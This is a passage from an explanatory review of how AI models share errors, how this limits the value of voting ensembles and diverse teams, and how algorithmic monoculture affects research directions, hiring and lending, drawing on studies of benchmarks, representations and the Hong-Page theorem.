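Changing supplier or design makes models' errors only somewhat less alike. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, still give the same wrong answer on about 40 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. Sharing a company adds 6.6 percentage points to this matching rate, and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company adds only 2.2 points, and accuracy matters far more. The regression implies a matching rate of about 74 per cent for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52 per cent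 for two that are each one standard deviation below. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

However, the random-picking baseline can understate how often independent models would agree, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every HELM question, three quarters of errors fall on one tempting option and the other two options share the rest equally. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the observed rate. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract better models.

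### Ten copies and ten different models

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy improves when copies of one model forecast together. Ten agents, all running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers was correct. The questions came from a benchmark about common misconceptions. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for effective votes the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. That difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from the other nine. A market of 40 agents reached 69.6 per cent.

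Begin and colleagues also tested four families of small models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) outside the market. Errors correlated at 0.68 on average between runs of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. Ten different models would therefore be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Five copies each of two models would be equivalent to only about 1.8, because nearly half of the pairs would be copies of the same model. Chen found a similar gap among newer models.

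*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so errors can be highly correlated just because the outcomes are the same for all three models. If half the events happened, two forecasters who ignored the questions and independently named random numbers between 40 and 60 per cent would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

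### How hard questions make independent models look alike

Question difficulty can create a correlation in much the same way. Suppose two models answer the same 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 90 per cent of the easy questions and 20 per cent of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each group.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy questions | 40.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
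| 50 hard questions | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| All 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Expected from overall accuracy alone | 30.25 | 20.25 | 49.5 |

Each model answers 55 per cent of the questions correctly. If their errors were uncorrelated, we would expect the two to agree on 50.5 of the 100 questions, but they agree on 75, and their errors have a correlation of 0.49. Yet once you know which questions are hard, neither model's errors help you predict the other's.

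Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in practice. Garg was also one of the researchers behind *Correlated Errors*, and the new study reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It borrows a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula can account for tempting wrong options. Jo and colleagues measured the correlation the formula left unexplained. When they let easiness vary between items, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

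This doesn't prove that the HELM models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If ten copies of one model took a test, they would all fail the same questions, so the formula would rate those questions as extremely hard and leave no correlation to explain. Similarly, when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated. Their similarity emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models.

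Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, for instance by sorting questions by exactly which models fail them. They advise researchers to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement to expect, to try several reasonable baselines, and to investigate when the results differ. Using this approach, they found that the Hugging Face models form two clusters that match who made the models better than what subjects they are good at. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture among those models. For HELM, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to work.

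The baseline matters to someone who wants to know why models fail together, and whether models from a different company would fail less often on the same questions. Someone choosing models for a vote doesn't need to settle it, because in the example above both models are wrong on 32.5 questions out of 100, and neither can correct the other on those, whatever the reason.

### Open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the similarity of the answers was measured with embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked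 to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, are the wrong comparison. Answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 in their study, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2 per cent above 0.8 for same-request pairs, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, so the answers are still more alike than different ideas would be.

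The answers can still be very concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of them included a river. In 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' own models, the share was 90.2 per cent. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river, which is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

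Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The number would be one if every model wrote in a distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. By this measure, the models overlap a good deal but are still fairly easy to tell apart.

### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

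Models might also be alike because they are all learning the same thing. Internally, a network turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and training data.

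Huh and colleagues measure how alike two networks are mainly by comparing neighbours. For each image, they list the k images with the closest representations in each network, then calculate the share that appears on both lists. If one network's nearest neighbours to a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the other's are a wolf, a fox and a horse, the score for that image is 2/3. Among 78 image models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more alike. Better language models also represented captions more similarly to how image models represented the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

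Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can also score higher by chance. Some measures give unrelated representations a higher score when each representation contains more numbers. Researchers also often report only the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best chance match tends to be higher for the deeper networks. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs belonged together, recalculated the scores and used the results as a baseline.

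After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. Networks still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to them. In the example, both networks would place the wolf near the dog, but possibly at different distances.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence of whole representations remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that local and global measures also differ in what they compare.

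Other critics doubt that models are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), alignment probably depends on the test data as well as on the models. Two models can also have similar representations and both be wrong, for example if both group whales with fish.

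### Converging on the truth and on the same mistakes

Two models that become more accurate inevitably become more alike, because they agree on more correct answers. This is harmless. The worry is about the mistakes that remain, and there the trend can look good or bad depending on what one counts. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Earlier pair | Later pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets right | 60 | 90 |
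| Questions both get wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Questions where both give the same wrong answer | 10 | 6 |
| Matching share of joint errors | 50% | 75% |
| First model's errors that the second gets right | 20 of 40 | 2 of 10 |

The later pair makes fewer shared mistakes, but when both models are wrong, they more often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors* measures how often those wrong answers match, so its finding that better models are more alike doesn't mean that they make more shared mistakes in total. Most users would be better off with the later pair. But someone who uses the second model to check the first catches only a fifth of the errors instead of half, which matters when one AI system oversees another.

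### What makes models alike

Rising ability has the clearest statistical link to models making the same errors, but it may not be a direct cause. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on questions with unusually tempting wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, strong models will also agree on the right answer and be marked wrong for it.

The effect of shared architecture is hard to separate from the effect of shared training data. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are other people's modifications of a few base models, so two models with the same architecture may also share most of their training. Neither a shared company nor a shared architecture can be the main explanation, since models with neither in common still give matching answers far more often than random picking would predict.

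Shared training data is a plausible cause of the similarity, but nobody has tested this well. Jiang and colleagues mention common data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were biased on much the same subjects as the models are now, with a correlation of 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned the biases from human writing, but the correlation is based on only five subject categories.

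For post-training, there are direct experiments. Developers usually first train a model to imitate good answers, then show it pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues used models that their developers had released both before and after this second step, called preference training. The table gives the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model:

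| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect. Before preference training, that model answered only 54.3 per cent of two-option questions correctly, and copies that are mostly guessing will make different mistakes. The Tulu results are more convincing. A further stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check, hardly changed the smaller model's figure.

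But these results concern copies of one model. Preference training makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which is enough to make its copies make the same mistakes. That could happen without OpenAI's models becoming any more like Google's. To show that preference training also makes different companies' models more alike, researchers would have to compare those models before and after it.

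### What lowers the correlation

Using different models is the best-supported remedy. It had the largest effect of the three remedies that Begin and colleagues compared, with a correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 within one model. Giving ten copies of one model different personas, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. This is an easy alternative for someone who has only one model, though personas alone hardly improved voting in Yang and colleagues' tests.

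Varying the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, lowered the correlation to 0.45 but also reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. In a separate test, copies all run at the same high temperature had a correlation of only 0.21, but their accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent, from about 70 per cent at ordinary settings.

Better prompts make open-ended writing somewhat more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied, and with the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers did not check the quality of the writing.

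## Varied problem-solvers and varied research programmes

Votes and averages combine finished answers, but problem-solvers can also build on each other's unfinished work, each starting where another got stuck. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) gave the best-known argument for choosing diverse solvers over the most able ones for such a team. They sum up their result as "diversity trumps ability". Others have used it to argue for hiring policies, university diversity requirements and more inclusive forms of democracy.

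### The Hong-Page theorem

In the model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a rule for searching. Given a particular starting solution, it always stops at the same place. The theorem assumes that:

- there is a single best solution, and all solvers agree on how good each solution is;
- no solver ever stops at a worse solution than it started from, and once it has stopped, searching again from there gets it no further;
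- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement;
- one solver is better on average than every other;
- a team stops only where all of its members are stuck;
- the organiser draws solvers at random, as many times as necessary, and can draw the same one repeatedly.

Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are then two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random together outperform the N₁ best solvers from a separate draw of N.

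The first half of the proof shows that a large random team always finds the best solution. Suppose each draw has at least a probability m of producing any given solver. At any solution except the best, some solver can move on, so a randomly drawn one is stuck there with a probability of at most 1 − m. All n members of a team are stuck there with a probability of at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If there are S solutions, the chance that the team has any sticking point short of the best is therefore at most:

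S(1 − m)ⁿ

With 100 solutions and six equally likely solvers, this is about 1 per cent for a team of 50 and shrinks further as the team grows.

The second half concerns the team of the N₁ best solvers. If N is large enough, the single best solver turns up at least N₁ times, so the team is made up entirely of its copies. Copies get stuck in the same places, so the team does no better than a single copy, which sometimes fails.

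*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 can move from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can move only from b to c, and solver 3 only from a to b. If they start from each solution equally often, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two 0.69. Here is where four possible pairs end up:

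| Pair | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of solver 1 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | c | c | d | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | d | d | d | d | 1.00 |

Solver 2 gets the pair past b, where solver 1 is stuck, and solver 1 gets it past c, where solver 2 is stuck. Solvers 1 and 3 also differ, but both are stuck at b, so solver 3 adds nothing. The two weaker solvers together even beat two copies of the best one. (*Fatal errors* claims that a group without solver 1 can't outperform it here, which is wrong if performance means average value, as it does for Hong and Page.)

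### Do the assumptions carry the conclusion?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. If you roll 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem thus compares the entire pool, including the best solver, with the best solver alone, after assuming that the pool can always solve the problem and that the best solver can't always do so.

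Hong and Page introduce their result with the example of an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 picked at random. The theorem doesn't apply to this choice, because its team of the best contains many copies of one applicant and its random team may have to be larger than the whole pool. Hong and Page say that the result requires a large random team, and that the identical copies are an artefact of the simple version of their proof. In a more general version, they say, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical.

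Thompson also found an actual error. The original theorem allows two solutions to have equal value, in which case solvers can move back and forth between them without improving. In her counterexample, three solvers together do no better than the best one alone. The proof can be repaired by assuming that no two solutions have equal value.

The theorem assumes that a copy of a solver adds nothing. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would probably divide up the work. But Li and colleagues found that merging repeated answers from one strong language model can improve on a single answer, so the theorem understates how useful copies of a language model are.

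*Fatal errors* also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, "ability trumps diversity". The theorem drops the copies and lets members disagree, so a team can become deadlocked. Under these assumptions, a team whose members never make a solution worse and agree on many of the answers beats a more varied team with slightly less ability. *Fatal errors* doesn't claim that this describes real teams, only that either result can be obtained by choosing the assumptions.

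*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, and says she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A theorem can be useful even if its proof is easy. The small example above shows that a solver's value to a team depends on where the others get stuck, but it doesn't show how often real teams have members who can get each other past every sticking point.

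### What the simulations show

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, think Hong and Page's simulations, not their theorem, are the main support for their claim. Each simulation places 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step lengths. It tries them in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement. The next team member continues from there, and the team stops when everyone is stuck. With steps of up to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

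These are the average values that Hong and Page's teams reached over 50 trials:

| Team size and longest possible step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 circles, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. The result is reliable within this model, but the random team gives up very little ability. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

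Thompson points out that the simulation also doesn't illustrate the theorem. A team at the second-highest point on the circle can improve only by moving to the highest. Solvers take steps of up to 20 points, so they can get there directly only if the highest point is among the next 20, which has about a 1 per cent chance. There is therefore nearly always a point short of the best where every solver in the pool is stuck, contrary to the theorem's assumptions.

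Thompson attributes the random team's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also notes that because the measure counts disagreements between solvers, one could rename it "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

But her test depends on a strange measure of diversity. Hong and Page compare the solvers' steps position by position, so a solver that tries steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one that tries 9, 5 and 6. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose steps covered as many different lengths as possible, without choosing anything at random. These teams did significantly better than random ones, which is good evidence that the variety of steps explains the result rather than randomness. *Diversity,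 Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends this explanation, and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about what kind of diversity they are measuring.

But the same finding makes the result less impressive. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that in nearly half of the cases with ten solvers and steps of up to 12, the random team's members together had every possible step, so the team could check everything that any solver in the pool could. A team that tries everything will beat one that tries only some things, however well chosen, as long as extra attempts carry no penalty. The model has no such penalty because only the final value counts, but with AI systems each extra attempt uses computation.

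### When ability carries over

Good solvers in Hong and Page's simulation are mostly lucky, because the values are random and a set of steps that works well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues object that an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. For example, someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of last year's cars should be able to judge this year's.

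They therefore made the landscapes smoother by giving random heights only to some of the points, on average at least four or five apart, and drawing straight lines between them. Ability now carried over from one landscape to another. Nearly all the best solvers used a step of 1, good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12, the longest available, good for jumping across a valley. Once the random points were more than about four apart, the team of the best solvers beat the random team by a small but consistent margin. With an average distance of six, for example, the best solvers reached 0.760 and the random ones 0.756.

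The random team again beat the team of the best solvers when there were more methods to choose from. With random points eight apart, the team of the best did better when steps could be up to 12 long, but the random team did better when they could be up to 24. As a rough rule, the team of the best won if the longest possible step was less than three times the average distance between the random points. The team of the best also did relatively better when teams were small.

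Reijula and Kuorikoski reached similar conclusions in a different way. They added a staircase of rising values that solvers could climb if they had the right steps. The best solvers did better in small teams and when the staircase needed only a few kinds of step. In large teams facing more complicated staircases, the random solvers had a slight advantage. They also tried an earlier Hong and Page model, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. When they varied the starting point and the order in which solvers applied their methods, neither kind of team was consistently better.

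In the simulations, varied teams do better when success on one problem says little about success on the next, many methods are available, and the team is large enough to try most of them. Teams chosen for ability do better when skill transfers between problems and attempts are few. In real groups, the relative value of diversity and ability also seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier work in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

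### Dividing the work in a research community

In Hong and Page's model, everybody works on the current best solution. Scientists more often have to choose between approaches that may each take years to produce results. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do best if some of its members pursue an approach that everyone in the community thinks is less likely to succeed.

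Suppose ten researchers can each work on method A or method B. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and B with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each extra person adds less than the one before. If all ten choose A because it is more promising, the chance that somebody succeeds is 79.9 per cent. If six work on A and four on B, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance is 88.7 per cent, which is higher than for any other split.

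Kitcher pointed out that self-interest can produce such a split. Suppose that whenever a method succeeds, one person working on it, chosen at random, gets a prize. If all ten people work on A, each has an 8 per cent chance of a prize, while the first to switch to B would have a 25 per cent chance. People keep switching until six are left on A, when nobody can gain by moving. In this example, competition for credit leads to the best division, though with other numbers it might only come close.

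Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that variety can disappear too early when researchers learn from each other's results. In his simulations, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better to them, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If early results happen to make the better method look bad, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors abandoned it after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and researchers revived it only in the 1980s.

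A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Say an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. Five teams each try the new treatment on ten patients and will give it up if it works for fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 6 per cent chance that they all abandon the better treatment. If each team looks only at its own results, each has a 17 per cent chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000.

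But working separately slows the teams down, because one of them is quite likely to keep using the worse treatment until it hears from the others. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, where communities with fewer links between scientists were more likely to settle on the better method but took longer to do so. Scientists with strong initial opinions could also keep both methods in use. When a community had both few links and stubborn members, however, variety lasted too long and hurt the results. The benefit comes from temporary variety, and the community still has to agree in the end.

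How often this matters is uncertain. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer links between scientists helped only in a narrow range of cases. In those cases, the methods were hard to tell apart because there were few scientists, the studies were small or the methods differed little in quality. In easier cases, sharing everything was faster and about as accurate.

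Other models suggest ways of preserving variety without cutting people off from each other. In simulations in Wu's *Better than best* (2024), groups whose members copied a random solution from among those better than their own could end up ahead of groups whose members always copied the best one. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that it was best to mix people with different abilities. But placing people with the same knowledge next to each other worked better in the long run, because it kept different bodies of knowledge alive across the network.

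All of these models assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* argues that real scientists may still disagree. One AI researcher may judge an approach by benchmark scores and another by how well people can understand the resulting system. Such disagreements could also keep researchers working on several approaches, even when everyone has seen all the results.

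### Has AI research narrowed?

Critics of AI research worry that the field has settled too early, much as Zollman's communities do. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?* by analysing the topics of AI papers in a large public collection of preprints. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computation.

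This is evidence of stagnation more than of narrowing, and it predates ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed. Counting topics also gives only a rough idea of how many approaches researchers are still pursuing. Papers on translation, protein structure and robotics could all use transformers, while two papers on language modelling could use quite different architectures.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that the approach the field has settled on is the best one. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the central ideas by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when they could run on graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012,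 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worries that the lottery is getting harder to escape, because companies now design chips specifically for the calculations today's networks use. An unusual design may run slowly on these chips whatever its merits, and few people will then bother to improve it. MiniMax's return to full attention partly fits this pattern, since one reason was that the software for recurrent layers was less mature.

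Her account explains how a good idea can lose, but it doesn't show that any particular neglected idea is good. Neural networks became practical when suitable chips arrived decades later, but many other neglected ideas might have failed on any hardware. Running well on cheap hardware is also an advantage to anyone who pays for the computation.

### The scaling objection

Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is an influential argument against looking for cleverer designs. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have always worked best in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on massive search or learning eventually outperformed them.

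Early measurements of language models seemed to confirm that design matters little compared with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer's loss fell predictably as they increased its size, its training data and the computation used. Changing its shape, for instance by making it deeper and narrower, had only a small effect. Transformers have remained the basis of most general-purpose models since then, and these models have continued to improve greatly.

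However, Kaplan and colleagues mostly compared transformers with other transformers. When they tried an older kind of recurrent network, it predicted words near the start of a text about as well but fell behind on later ones, so design mattered. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that they improved at different rates with size, and that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. Dropping a design after a small test is therefore risky, and adopting one is just as risky, as MiniMax discovered with its hybrid.

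*The Bitter Lesson* recommends methods that keep improving with more computation, not any single architecture, and there may be several such methods. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were the right path, because they learn mainly by imitating what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the networks behind modern computer vision, has a different objection. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that intelligent systems need a model of the world that lets them predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. He proposes training networks to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. A system can predict that a tree will still be there in a minute without predicting how each leaf will move. He maintains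 that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

The image and video models that LeCun's colleagues at Meta built along the lines of his proposal use transformers, and they differ from language models mainly in what they learn to predict. A person can therefore agree with LeCun that the field needs other approaches and still think the transformer is a good component.

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence. In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Models have improved a great deal since then, partly through larger scale and partly through new training methods, so the results give both sides some support.

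### Keeping options open

A field can benefit from studying several approaches even if combining them would not improve any system available today. Suppose the leading approach is worth 100 and a rival is worth 60, but further research has a 10 per cent chance of making the rival worth 300. Anyone who needs a system now should use the leader. But if the leader stays at 100, continuing to study the rival raises the expected value of the best approach available later from 100 to 120 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300), so the research is worth doing if it costs less than 20.

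Recurrent layers are a good example. After transformers largely displaced recurrent networks in language modelling, a developer who wanted the best language model had little reason to choose a recurrent one. Some researchers kept improving recurrent networks, and recurrent layers are now part of several large hybrid models.

The scaling objection applies here if more computation is likely to raise the leader to 300 as well. The rival's possible success then adds nothing, and the money would be better spent on the leader. The case for variety is stronger if the leader may run into a limit that the rival doesn't share. A rival that depends on the same data, chips and training method protects much less against such a limit, however different its layers are.

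## Shared failures when many rely on the same or similar models

People who use finished AI systems can want variety for much the same reason a research field does. If thousands of organisations depend on one model, its failure affects all of them. This kind of dependence is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's crop if every farm grows the same variety.

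### The monoculture argument

The argument that shared models increase harm has three steps. First, systems that share a model or training data fail on the same cases. Second, their failures therefore cluster, affecting one person many times or many organisations at once. Third, clustered failures do more harm than the same number spread out.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for exact copies of a model. It holds to varying degrees for models that are only similar, and models from different companies share many of their errors.

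The second premise concerns how failures are grouped, not how many there are. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of good applicants. If they all use the same model, 5 per cent of good applicants are refused by all ten lenders and the rest by none. If their models err independently, about 40 per cent are refused at least once, but almost none are refused by all ten. In both cases, the average is half a wrongful refusal per good applicant.

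The third premise holds when one working system is enough to prevent the harm, but not when one broken system is enough to cause it. An applicant needs only one loan, so if nine of ten lenders refuse her she loses some time, but if all ten do she may lose the house. Now suppose ten firms hold copies of the same secret file, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it. One leak does all the damage, so it is better if the firms fail together, because the chance of disaster is then 5 per cent instead of the roughly 40 per cent it would be if they failed independently.

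### A better ranking that leaves both employers worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong and the shared model is the most accurate one available. In their model, two employers choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same applicants. Each employer hires the highest applicant still available on either its own ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate but identical for every employer that uses it.

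Here is a small example. One of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. An employer's own ranking puts the excellent applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm puts her first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 15 per cent. An employer's chance of hiring her depends on what both employers do:

| | Other employer uses its own ranking | Other employer uses the algorithm |
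|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own ranking | 44% | 42.25% |
| This employer uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring her, compared with 44 per cent if both had kept their own rankings. Both miss her when the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 15 per cent of the time. With separate rankings, the second employer often hires her after the first has overlooked her, so both miss her only 12 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

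Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some more accurate shared ranking that has this effect. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, an employer who picks second must do better on average when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions. In another, sharing makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 applicants the employer who picks second is better off sharing.

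The calculated losses are small. In one case with two employers, sharing an algorithm reduced the total value of the people hired by about 4 per cent. In another with three, each employer got a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the employers' own rankings leaves everyone better off, so the result is a reason to doubt that small gains in accuracy are worth a loss of independence.

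### Does monoculture shut people out?

Critics more often worry that an applicant whom a shared algorithm rates poorly will never find work. Raghavan has since questioned this argument with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. Someone who comes second on a shared ranking gets the second job, whereas someone who comes second on every separate ranking can end up with nothing, because each employer prefers somebody else. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm determines the outcome.

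This reply holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't apply to someone whose speech no recogniser can transcribe because of her accent, since recognising her would take nothing away from other users. The number of loans may or may not be fixed. If lenders approve everyone above a certain score, variety among their models lets more people borrow, including more who can't repay.

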